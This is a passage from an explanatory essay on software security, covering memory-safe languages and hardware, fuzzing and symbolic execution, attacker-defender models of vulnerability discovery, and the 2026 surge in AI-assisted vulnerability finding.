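The more thorough approach is to keep the program from ever entering the absurd state. A program has *memory safety* if it can read and write only the memory it is allowed to. This rules out buffer overflows and *use-after-free*, in which a program frees a block of memory but keeps using its address after the block has been reused for something else.

Rust is a newer language for the kind of work usually done in C. An array in Rust carries its length, and the program checks each access against that length unless the compiler can tell in advance that the access is safe. To prevent use-after-free, the compiler tracks which part of the program owns each block of memory and rejects code that could use a block after giving it up. Written in Rust, the login routine would stop at the seventeenth letter. The shop's server might still crash, depending on how the programmer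 had handled the error, but the stranger would not be logged in.

Some code can't follow Rust's rules, such as code that controls hardware directly or calls old C code. Rust lets programmers mark these passages as `unsafe` and take responsibility for them. A Rust program can therefore still have overflows, and how much Rust reduces them has to be measured in practice.

The best evidence comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 per cent of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, according to figures cited in *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), a report by a Google engineer, puts the share below 20 per cent for 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because other flaws became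 more common.

Vander Stoep also reports that Android contained about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The flaw was a buffer overflow in `unsafe` code that handles images. Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway, because the allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that no program may touch.

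A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, and the comparison isn't quite even. The C and C++ figure is historical and comes from code that people have attacked for many years, while most of the Rust is recent. Google is also reporting on its own decision. But the gap is so large that if the true rate for Rust were five times higher, it would still be a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. About 4 per cent of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is `unsafe`. If those lines had flaws at the same rate as the C and C++ code, one would expect about 200.

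### Hardware that checks

Rust does little for the C code that already exists. CHERI, a processor design, protects C programs without requiring a complete rewrite. It replaces each pointer with a *capability*, which holds an address, the limits of the block it refers to, and what the program may do there. The processor checks every access against those limits. A hidden tag bit marks a genuine capability, so an attacker can't make one by writing the right bytes into memory. On such a machine, a program couldn't use a pointer to the shop's 16-byte buffer to write a seventeenth byte.

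Schreyer's master's thesis, done with Ericsson, examined what happens when the hardware malfunctions. Attackers can cause faults in a chip, for example by disturbing its power supply, and sometimes from software, by reading the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Schreyer emulated a CHERI processor and simulated faults that flipped bits in its capabilities or skipped its checks. A buffer overflow, a hijacked return, a data-only attack and a use-after-free all succeeded with one or two precisely placed faults.

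CHERI's designers explicitly exclude physical attacks from their threat model, so this doesn't refute their claims. None of the four attacks worked without a fault. The emulator also let Schreyer hit exactly the right bit at the right moment, which would be much harder on a real chip, so the thesis treats one or two faults as a lower bound. The result changes little for a server in a locked room, but it matters more for a car or a sensor that an attacker can take home, because memory safety depends on the circuit that enforces it working correctly.

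*Memory tagging* uses fewer resources but is less exact. The processor gives each block of memory a secret number, called a tag, and a program can access the block only through a pointer with the same tag. Neighbouring blocks get different tags, so an overflow from one into the next fails. When the system reuses a block, it changes the tag so that old pointers stop working. Arm's version, published in 2019, has four-bit tags, which allow only sixteen values, so a pointer with a random tag would pass the check about once in sixteen tries. If each failure crashes the program, those are poor odds for an attacker, but the defence again depends on a secret. Researchers have shown that an attacker can learn the tags on Google's Pixel phones from the processor's timing.

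Apple considered the original design too weak to use against attackers and spent about five years on a stronger one, which it announced in September 2025. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes tagging, allocators that keep different types of data apart, and measures to keep the tags secret. Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild earlier exploit chains against the new design and could not, even by swapping in new flaws. Apple acknowledges that an overflow within a single block can still succeed. If a program kept the customer's name and the login record in one block, both would have the same tag, and the twenty letters could again overwrite the login record.

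In May 2026 Calif, a small security company, announced an exploit that took over the kernel of a Mac with this protection switched on. It was a data-only attack that combined two flaws. The company's researchers found the flaws on 25 April and had the exploit working by 1 May, with help from Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic. The exploit only works for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Apple has since fixed the flaws, and *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) gives details of them.

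### An arms race, or a job half done

*The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls the history since the Morris worm a "cat-and-mouse game". That description is accurate for the partial defences. Attackers got past canaries, W⊕X, ASLR and control-flow integrity, and the first public exploit against Apple's system came about eight months after the system was announced. Schreyer cites a Google estimate that memory-safety flaws still make up about 75 per cent of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day attacks across the industry.

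Even so, these defences made attacks more expensive. In 1988 one 536-byte message was enough for an attack. Apple now puts the cost of the exploit chains that spyware companies use against iPhones in the millions of dollars, and says that they are aimed at very few people. Apple has an interest in saying so, but its claim fits Böhme's observation that a step which once completed an attack on a phone is now only the beginning of one. A defence that attackers can get past may still deter most of them as long as the price stays high. It may not stay high, given what a few experts did in six days with an AI model.

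The Android figures favour the view that people can eliminate buffer overflows but mostly haven't. The number of memory-safety flaws fell by more than three-quarters in five years while many people were looking for them, which would not have happened if attackers always caught up. A canary leaves the overflow in the program and tries to limit the consequences, so its designers have to anticipate what an attacker will do next. A length check prevents the overflowing write, so nobody has to predict how an attacker would use it. Memory tagging falls between the two, because it blocks most bad accesses but leaves the faulty code in place and depends on a secret.

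Old code explains much of the delay, but Google was also still adding new C++ in 2025. Vander Stoep's figures for the Android code that Google wrote itself show only slightly more net new lines of Rust than of C++ in the first three quarters of that year. He expects C and C++ to persist, and notes that an operating system can't do without some unsafe code. Overflows in large systems will therefore probably decline steeply but not disappear, and the partial defences will still have to cover those that remain.

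Even a complete end to memory-safety flaws would not refute the pessimists' first premise, that complex software contains vulnerabilities. More than 80 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were of other kinds. These may matter less on average, since attackers seem to strongly prefer memory-safety flaws, but some are just as useful to an intruder. If the shop rewrote its server in Rust and forgot to check for the dots, the program would compile without errors and send out the password file, because it would read only bytes it was allowed to read.

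## Why testing cannot cover all inputs and how attackers search them

Even if the shop rewrote its server in Rust, somebody would still have to find the missing check on the dots. Programmers mostly look for such mistakes by testing. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Testing alone could show that the server is secure only if the shop tried every request the server could receive. The set of all inputs a program could receive is its *input space*.

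### How many inputs there are

Two bytes have 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible combinations, and *n* bytes have 256ⁿ. A sixteen-byte name in the shop's login form therefore has 256¹⁶ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion names a second would need about 10²² years to try them all, which is hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe.

A program that reads one megabyte has 256 to the power 1,000,000 possible inputs, which is about 10 to the power 2,408,000. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) use a smaller, round figure, 10 to the power 1,000,000, and compare it with the 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The difference doesn't matter in practice, since nobody will run even 10³⁰ tests.

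The number of possible inputs can overstate how hard a flaw is to find, though, because a program treats most inputs alike. In the C version of the login routine, every name longer than sixteen bytes overflows the buffer, so a tester who tries one short name and one long one has found the flaw. A flaw is harder to find when few inputs reveal it. The request `../../etc/passwd`, which goes up two folders and then names the password file on a Unix machine, is sixteen characters long. Someone typing sixteen random bytes would produce it once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts on average, but someone who has read about directory traversal would type it within the first few.

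### Inputs that no customer sends

Programmers mostly write tests for what a program is supposed to do. The shop's tests would check that customers can log in, that a wrong password fails and that a missing page produces an error message. Customers then test the server further by using it, which also samples ordinary behaviour.

If ordinary traffic triggers a flaw once in 10¹² requests, a shop with a million requests a day would expect to see it once in about 2,700 years. That is excellent reliability for customers, but an attacker who knows the right request can trigger the flaw immediately. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod likewise say that testing can make systems work well enough in common cases to sell, but can't make them secure in an adversarial environment. Böhme attributes the gap to how people read code. Developers read it to add features and fix bugs, while attackers look for behavior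 that nobody intended.

### Random characters

An easy way to test a program beyond ordinary use is *fuzzing*, which *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines as running a program again and again on generated inputs, many of them malformed. The idea for the first well-known study came when one of its three authors was working from home over a telephone line during a storm. Noise on the line kept adding stray characters to his commands, and he was surprised to find that they crashed basic Unix programs. The University of Wisconsin dates the resulting student project to autumn 1988, the same term as the Morris worm, and the study appeared in a journal in December 1990.

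Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, wrote a program called `fuzz` that produced random characters, up to 100,000 at a time, and fed them to 88 utilities such as editors, compilers and mail programs. They counted only crashes and hangs as failures. On the six versions of Unix that they tested thoroughly, between 24.5 and 33.3 per cent of the utilities failed. The lowest failure rate, 12 of 49 programs, was on IBM's AIX, which had been through commercial product testing. This was hardly better than the rate on Sun's version, where 21 of 83 failed.

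Many of the crashes came from programs that ran past the end of an array. Two of them, in programs for transferring files and logging in to other machines, came from `gets`, the routine the worm exploited in fingerd.

Someone who understands a crash found by random testing can use the same mistake to produce an effect they choose. Random testing found that the five characters `!o%8f` crashed the C shell, a command interpreter. They are an instruction to repeat the last command beginning with "o%8f". There was no such command, so the shell put the text into an error message and passed the message to a printing routine, which took `%8f` as an instruction to print a number eight characters wide. After working this out, Miller and colleagues wrote a similar string by hand with a width of 888,888,888 characters, which made most versions of the shell hang while printing spaces.

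A crash is not necessarily a vulnerability. For example, users who crash their own editor haven't attacked anyone. Miller and colleagues also said they couldn't estimate how many bugs remained. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) repeated the exercise and found that reliability had improved noticeably, although failure rates were still significant. The researchers could not crash any of the network services they tested. Purely random input finds flaws that a large share of inputs trigger, which are also the easiest for a defender to remove.

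### Four secret bytes

Finding rarer flaws takes a better search than sending random requests. Suppose the shop's server contains a forgotten maintenance command. If a request begins with four particular bytes, the server copies the rest of it into a small buffer without checking the length. Each random request has a 1 in 256⁴ chance of beginning with those bytes, so a tester would need about 4.3 billion tries on average. At a thousand tries a second, this takes about fifty days.

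Now suppose the tester learns after each byte whether it was right. The first byte takes 256 random guesses on average, and the tester can then move on to the second. Four bytes take 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses, which takes about a second. The number of possible inputs is the same, but each further byte now adds 256 guesses instead of multiplying the number of guesses by 256.

*Coverage-guided fuzzing* gets this kind of feedback from the program itself. The tester builds the program with extra instructions that record which parts of the code run. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, changes one at random and runs the program on the result. If the changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and later changes it further. For example, if the server compares the bytes one at a time, the first request with the right first byte reaches the second comparison, which is new code. *Fuzzing*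 (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) explains that the fuzzer gradually gets deeper into the program this way.

A real fuzzer would need more than 1,024 tries, because it also has to pick the right byte to change. If each try changes one random byte of its best four-byte input so far, the chance of progress is 1 in 1,024 at each of the four steps, so it needs about 4,000 tries. Blind guessing would need about a million times as many.

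The feedback disappears if the server compares all four bytes in a single instruction. A request with three bytes right then runs the same code as a request with none right, so the fuzzer again needs 4.3 billion tries. *Symbolic execution* can deal with this by treating the input as unknown quantities instead of actual bytes and working out what must be true of them for the program to take a given path. The tool might find, for example, that the first four bytes, read as one number, must equal 1,936,222,578. It passes this condition to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, and the solver returns the right bytes without guessing.

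| Method | Average tries, 4 secret bytes | Average tries, 16 secret bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4.3 billion | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Feedback after each byte | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Solving the program's own condition | 1 | 1 |

The last row leaves out the time the tool needs to find the condition, which can be very long. A program that makes thirty independent yes-or-no decisions has 2³⁰ (about a billion) paths, and loops add more. Some conditions are too hard for a solver, including those cryptographers designed to be hard to reverse. A simple fuzzer that runs thousands of tests a second may therefore find an easy flaw before a more sophisticated tool has finished its analysis.

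All these tools also need a way to recognise a failure. Testers commonly add *sanitizers*, extra checks that stop the program as soon as it makes an illegal memory access, since a small overflow might otherwise pass unnoticed. But a server that sends out its password file doesn't crash or break any memory rule. A fuzzer could produce the request with the dots and record the response as normal unless someone had specified which files the server must never send.

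### Looking for the mistake instead of the input

After the Morris worm, the Berkeley group searched the code of its network services for `gets` and needed no test inputs to do so. *Static analysers* automate this sort of reading. Some match simple patterns, such as calls to dangerous routines. Others follow data through the code, and could report that unchecked text from a request reaches the command that opens a file. That report covers every request that takes the same route, even if random testing would be unlikely to produce one.

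Code that looks wrong may be harmless. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 analysers from the research literature. Most concentrated on a few well-known kinds of mistake, and the flaws they detected were rarely exploitable. The developers had also tested them on too few examples to support firm conclusions. An attacker with a long list of suspicious lines still has to work out which ones an input can reach and what that input must look like.

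Human readers can do both jobs, and they sometimes find what a long automated search has missed. Böhme's example is Suricata, an open-source program that watches network traffic for attacks. After years of fuzzing, a careful manual audit found a one-line bug that could make the program divide by zero, which an attacker might have used to stop it working. One plausible explanation is that reaching a line of code is much easier than reaching it with the one harmful value. A fuzzer could run a division millions of times without the divisor ever being zero, and coverage feedback does not measure whether the divisor is getting closer to zero. A person reading the line only has to ask whether the divisor can be zero and trace where it comes from.

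Language models now do some of this reading. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and in the engines in Chrome and Firefox that run JavaScript, the language of programs inside web pages. It gave each model a vulnerable version of the software and asked for an input that triggered the flaw. Random bytes are almost useless for this, because the input to a browser engine has to be a valid program, and that program may have to make the engine optimise a piece of code, arrange objects in memory in a certain way and then clear out unused memory at the wrong moment.

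The strongest of the six systems tested, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.5, solved 58 per cent of the 344 tasks. GLM-5, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved 13. These flaws were already public, so some may have been in the models' training data, and a flaw is easier to find when somebody has pointed to it. But the work also turned up two zero-days in Chrome's engine, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for one of them. A model searches through possible mistakes in the code, so the number of possible inputs is a poor guide to how long the search will take.

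### Why each further flaw costs more

Böhme (2023) called fuzzing both surprisingly efficient and exponentially costly. The evidence comes from *Fuzzing*, in which Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time. They ran LibFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer, for six hours on each of 263 open-source programs, with four repetitions, and on each of 25 programs known to contain a vulnerability, with twenty repetitions. They also ran AFL, another coverage-guided fuzzer, on six more programs with ten repetitions, in most cases for 96 hours.

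The researchers simulated larger numbers of machines by counting six hours on one machine as, for example, 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead. Real machines would do worse, so the simulation overstates how much a searcher gains from adding machines.

Each doubling of the number of machines found roughly the same number of additional vulnerabilities, and a straight line fitted to this relationship explained more than 97 per cent of the variation. If one doubling finds one more flaw, finding ten more takes about a thousand times as many machines, and finding twenty more takes about a million times as many. But 512 machines took less than a minute to find the same flaws that one machine had found in 5 hours 40 minutes.

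Böhme and Falk explain this with a simple model. If each random test triggers flaw *i* with probability *pᵢ*, then *N* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ. The expected number of flaws found is therefore

Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ], added up over all the flaws.

A flaw is likely to turn up once *N* passes 1/*pᵢ*. Suppose one test in 1,000 triggers the most common flaw, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the next, and so on. Testers can then expect to find about one more flaw each time *N* doubles. The tenth flaw takes about 512,000 tests, and the thirtieth about 537 billion. This pattern depends on the flaws ranging from common to very rare. If they were all equally rare, they would start turning up at about the same time. Böhme and Falk inferred this range from the straight lines in their data and did not measure it directly.

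Progress was not always so regular. In Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. With libxml2, a library for reading structured text, coverage suddenly rose faster. Böhme and Falk ran that search for three months, and their graph of coverage had two straight stretches, the second steeper than the first. An attacker or defender who extrapolated from the first stretch would have underestimated later coverage.

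Böhme and Falk also apply the law to Google, which was then fuzzing on 25,000 machines. They suppose that Google stops finding bugs, runs 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and fixes five more. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines then finds another in a month at about 15 per cent or less. This looks too low, because five flaws for a hundredfold increase in machines is 5 / log₂(100), or about 0.75 flaws per doubling. If finds occur independently, the attacker's chance of at least one is about 53 per cent. The attacker would still have to pay for twice as many machines as a very large company, so the law remains encouraging for a defender who has already searched hard.

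But the result applies only to somebody who keeps using the same fuzzer. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about it, several replied that they would improve the fuzzer instead of buying machines. One pointed out that a fuzzer that understands a program's input format can cover more code with a fraction of the computing. In the example of the four secret bytes, changing the method cut the work from 4.3 billion tries to about a thousand, and then to one. The exponential cost therefore protects a system against attackers who have the defenders' methods and more money, but gives little protection against an attacker with a better method.

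### Can a large enough search always find a way in?

The last step of the pessimists' argument is that an attacker can break the system. People often defend this step by saying that a large enough search will find a way in.

An attacker's search can't find a harmful input if none exists. A routine that stops copying after sixteen bytes never writes a seventeenth, whatever it receives. That reasoning covers all 10 to the power 2,408,000 one-megabyte inputs without testing any of them. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod say that a proof, unlike testing, can cover all cases. Testing can also do so for a small enough part of a program. If a routine's result depends only on two bytes of input, a tester can try all 65,536 combinations in about a minute. A huge input space makes it hard to rule out a harmful input by testing, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

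A search can also fail because the attacker can't tell whether a guess is close. Cryptography depends on this. A modern key may have 128 bits, which gives 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, as many as a sixteen-byte name. With a well-designed cipher, a key that is wrong in one bit produces output as useless as a key that is wrong in every bit, so the attacker can't improve a guess step by step. The size of the space then protects the defender, because a billion machines each trying a billion keys a second would need about five trillion years on average to find the key.

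Böhme notes that the security of cryptography also depends on assumptions about the attacker's computing power and how hard certain mathematical problems are. For example, the RSA cipher is secure only if nobody can efficiently split large numbers into their prime factors, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could do.

Feedback can also leak by accident. If a server compares a sixteen-byte secret one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. This timing difference is a *side channel*, a leak of information through a physical effect of computing. An attacker who can measure it precisely enough needs about 4,096 guesses instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸, but may have to repeat each guess many times to average out network delays.

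How much feedback attackers get depends on whether they have a copy of the program. With a copy, they can add coverage recording, run the program on their own machines and crash it as often as they like, and the victim sees nothing until the finished exploit arrives. If the shop wrote its own server and kept the code private, a stranger could study only the server's responses, and a flood of strange requests might attract attention. Keeping the code private slows the search, but it would hardly help against a bug like the missing check on the dots, which takes very few guesses to find.

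Finally, a search may cost more than its result is worth. If a machine that makes a thousand tries a second costs five cents an hour, guessing the four secret bytes at random costs about $60. Guessing eight bytes would cost about $256 billion, and no attacker would spend that to read a shop's password file. If a method with feedback works, however, eight bytes take about two thousand tries. The number of victims also matters. A search that costs $100,000 isn't worth running against one small shop, but it may pay very well if a million shops run the same server.

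## Whether defenders can find and fix flaws faster than attackers find them

An intruder who wants the shop's password file needs to find only one flaw that exposes it, while the shop has to remove all such flaws. The third step of the pessimists' argument relies largely on this difference. But defenders usually have more people and machines than any one attacker, they can read the source code, and each fix removes a flaw permanently. Whether these advantages make up for the harder task depends mostly on how many flaws there are and how often the two sides find the same ones.

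### Anderson's calculation

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson calculated how a part-time attacker would fare against a defender with far greater resources. He imagined a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker, Paddy, works for the IRA and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The defender, Brian, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

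Let *N* be the number of bugs, *r* the hourly rate at which testing finds any particular bug, and *T* the hours of testing. The chance of finding a particular bug is 1 − e^(−*rT*). When *rT* is small, this is about *rT*, so the expected number of bugs found is about *NrT*.

| | Paddy | Brian |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing in a year, *T* | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Bugs found in a year, *NrT* | 1 | 10,000 |
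| Chance of having found one particular bug, *rT* | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |

Brian finds 10,000 bugs in the time Paddy finds one. Brian's 10,000 are only 1 per cent of the total, so the chance that they include Paddy's bug is also 1 per cent.

Anderson gives different results for Brian, 100,000 bugs and a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's bug. These would require 100 million hours of testing, ten times what he gives Brian. He also says that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years, but on Anderson's own inputs the chance by then is still only about 10 per cent, and Paddy can expect to have found nine more bugs. The error overstates the defender's chances, so correcting it strengthens Anderson's conclusion that even a moderately equipped attacker can break anything large and complex.

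Anderson considered three ways the defender's odds might improve. First, only 1 per cent of the bugs might matter for security. Paddy would then need about a hundred helpers to find one a year, but Brian's chance of having found the same one would still be 1 per cent. Second, a single change might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler might remove all the stack overflows. Android's move to Rust is an example, and it works because nobody has to find the individual bugs. Third, the part of the system that security depends on might be small enough for somebody to find all its bugs, although Anderson doubted that the market would produce such a system soon.

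### What the calculation leaves out

Anderson assumed that all bugs are equally hard to find. Böhme and Falk's fuzzing results suggest that bugs range from common to very rare, which helps the defender at first. Suppose a thousand of the million bugs are a thousand times easier to find than the rest. Paddy can now expect to find about two bugs a year, one easy and one hard. Brian finds practically all the easy ones in his 10 million hours, so he will have found about half of Paddy's bugs instead of one in a hundred. After Brian fixes the easy bugs, though, Paddy can still expect to find about one hard bug a year, and the chance that Brian has already found it is again 1 per cent.

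Developers can also search their code before they release it, when attackers have no copy and no customer has to install a fix. In Anderson's example, a year's head start would let Brian, the defender, remove only 1 per cent of the bugs. A head start helps much more if the search finds most of the bugs.

Defenders can also share the results of a search. If a million shops run the same server, one shop's bug report can protect all of them. Schneier makes this point in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, where he writes that attackers can never again use the flaws Mozilla fixed in its Firefox browser. Those fixes protect only updated copies of Firefox, and many owners install patches late, as Slammer showed.

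An attacker who has to get through four layers of protection needs a flaw in each one, so the defender can stop them by removing the flaws from any one layer. Suppose the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in each layer within a year. The chance of getting through all four is then 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. If the defender cuts the chance for just one layer from 50 to 5 per cent, the total falls to about 0.6 per cent. This assumes that the layers fail independently, which they may not if they all rely on the same kernel.

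Layers of defense also protect less if attackers can chain flaws together cheaply. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) cites a test in which Mythos Preview, working from known flaws, built a complete chain within hours and produced eight different exploits for well under $20,000.

A defender can also make undiscovered flaws harder to reach. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes how Anthropic used its Claude models to look for unnecessarily exposed code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, a program for connecting securely to other machines, a stranger could reach about 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before logging in, even if the administrator had switched the feature off. The first correction left two gaps. After a second round of changes,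 a stranger could reach about a fifth less code before logging in. In Anderson's terms, this lowers *N* for an outside attacker without anyone finding a bug. Anthropic has found many individual flaws itself, but it argues that hunting for them scales poorly and never guarantees security, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*.

### Why cryptography is different

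In *Cyber Pioneers Ponder Past as Prologue*, Schneier (June 2026) returned to a contrast he has drawn since 2000. Adding one bit to a cryptographic key takes the defender almost no extra work but doubles the attacker's work.

Brian gets no such return in Anderson's example. If he doubles his testing to 20 million hours, his costs double and his chance of having found Paddy's bug rises from 1 to 2 per cent. Even if he fixes everything he finds, Paddy can still find new bugs at 98 per cent of the original rate. Schneier describes computer security as a fairly balanced arms race, in which a new attack or defence can shift the advantage overnight.

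Under Böhme and Falk's law, each further flaw takes about twice as much work to find as the last. Defenders can make an attacker's search exponentially harder by fixing the easier flaws, but they have to do the same growing work to find those flaws first. A longer cryptographic key makes an attacker's work exponentially harder with almost no extra work for the defender. But as Schneier has long pointed out, cryptography protects nobody until it is written into software, which runs on an operating system and hardware with flaws of their own.

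### Sparse and dense flaws

Vulnerabilities are *sparse* in a program if there are so few that fixing the ones people find noticeably reduces what is left for attackers. They are *dense* if there are so many that the fixes make hardly any difference.

Suppose an attacker needs a month on average to find a vulnerability, and the defenders then fix ten. If the software started with 20 equally findable vulnerabilities, the attacker now needs two months. If it started with 10,000, the attacker needs only about 45 minutes longer than before. In the second case the defenders would do better to spend their money on a safer language, on reducing the code that strangers can reach, or on limiting the damage from a break-in.

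New code also adds vulnerabilities. If programmers add 100 to a product every year and defenders remove a fifth of the total every year, the number settles at 500. It can fall below that only if defenders remove a larger share or get programmers to add fewer.

*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, is the best-known attempt to see whether a real system was running out of flaws. They studied fifteen releases of OpenBSD, a version of Unix whose developers put unusual effort into security, over seven and a half years. They worked out when each reported vulnerability had entered the code, and found that about 62 per cent predated the first release in the study.

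Reports of these old vulnerabilities became significantly less frequent, as one would expect if flaws are sparse enough that fixing them leaves noticeably fewer to find. But the decline was slow, and the median lifetime of an old vulnerability was at least 2.6 years. Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. The study is still decent evidence that patient work on stable code makes it more secure, though OpenBSD is a favourable case.

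### How often two people find the same flaw

The overlap between two independent searches of a program can give a rough estimate of how many flaws it contains. Biologists count the fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many fish in the next catch have marks. If one search finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the total is about *ab*/*m*. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the estimated total is 200, with 50 still undiscovered. If only one is the same, the estimate is 10,000. Anderson's figures fit the formula, since Brian's 10,000 bugs, Paddy's one and an expected overlap of 0.01 give a million.

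The estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. It can be too high if the teams look in different parts of the program.

Researchers have measured this overlap in two ways. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied more than 200 exploits, most of which their owners had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a stockpile each year. At that rate, more than half would still be secret after ten years. Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities in 2017 and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent have at least two independent discoverers within a year.

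The second figure is probably higher partly because it covers flaws that people reported in heavily searched products such as browsers and phones, while the RAND figure covers flaws that someone kept because they were useful. Both are well above the 1 per cent in Anderson's example. But even at 20 per cent, an attacker would still have four-fifths of a secret stockpile after a year of searching by everyone else.

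### The searches of 2026

These studies describe a time when finding flaws depended on scarce experts and on fuzzers that took work to set up. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that later helped Calif to break Apple's memory protection. Under an effort called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organisations so that they could search their own software first. In May Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. In June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

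Mozilla used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and fixed them. TechBriefly (2026) reported that this was ten times as many as another Claude model had found in an earlier version of the browser. Cloudflare, whose software contained the Cloudbleed flaw, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity.

Other companies' figures rose steeply too. NDTV (2026) counted 3,686 security fixes in the desktop versions of Google Chrome between January and October, nearly fourteen times the 270 in all of 2025. Microsoft fixed 4,265 flaws that required users to install an update, up from 1,209 the year before, and Oracle's fixes rose from 1,379 to 3,561.

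Chrome is the most telling of these because Google had already spent years fuzzing it on thousands of machines and paying outsiders to report bugs, yet thousands of flaws apparently remained. The fixes vary in severity, and nobody knows exactly how many are due to AI. But an increase this large makes it unlikely that the earlier searches had left few flaws.

The number of published flaws across the industry has also more than doubled. Most publicly known flaws receive a number in an international catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use, counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

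Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but VulnCheck could credit only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, so his judgement goes well beyond the documented cases. According to Zero Day Clock, a public tracking site, the catalogue grew partly because more organisations are now allowed to assign numbers to flaws.

### How many of these flaws attackers use

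The counts of flaws that attackers have used are far smaller, and they differ because they measure different things. VulnCheck has two such counts. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) describes its catalogue of exploited flaws, and Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) gives the count from machines that VulnCheck puts on the internet to record attacks. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a stricter list.

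| Counter | What it counts | Figure for 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's catalogue | flaws added this year because attackers had used them | 1,363 by mid-November | Clubic |
| VulnCheck's sensors | flaws in attacks that its machines recorded | 694, January to November | Help Net Security |
| CISA's list | flaws that CISA confirmed attackers had used | 283 by autumn, against 245 in all of 2025 | NDTV |
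| Zero Day Clock | flaws that one of several catalogues listed for the first time | 674 in eight months | Zero Day Clock |

VulnCheck says that about 1.4 per cent of published vulnerabilities are exploited and that this share has stayed stable. NDTV's figures for CISA give about 0.3 per cent. Zero Day Clock does not calculate this share, because letting more organisations issue CVE numbers increases the published total without increasing the number of attacks.

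If the number of published flaws doubled while the share exploited stayed at 1.4 per cent, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. CISA's list grew by only about 16 per cent, with part of the year still to go. Kaspersky, which sells antivirus software, found that 21 per cent more Windows users and 37 per cent more Linux users encountered exploits in the third quarter than in the second, according to CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026). Attacks therefore seem to have increased, though by most of these measures they grew less than the number of published flaws. Evidence of an attack can also take months to surface.

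The low share of flaws that attackers exploit is weak evidence that defenders are winning. The share may be low because many flaws are useless to attackers, but it could also be low when flaws are plentiful, because attackers who already have one reliable way in have little reason to try the other 99.

### Finding has outrun fixing

Anderson joked that after a few years Brian would send in so many bug reports that Microsoft would stop reading them. Anthropic described a similar problem in May 2026, saying that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws AI finds.

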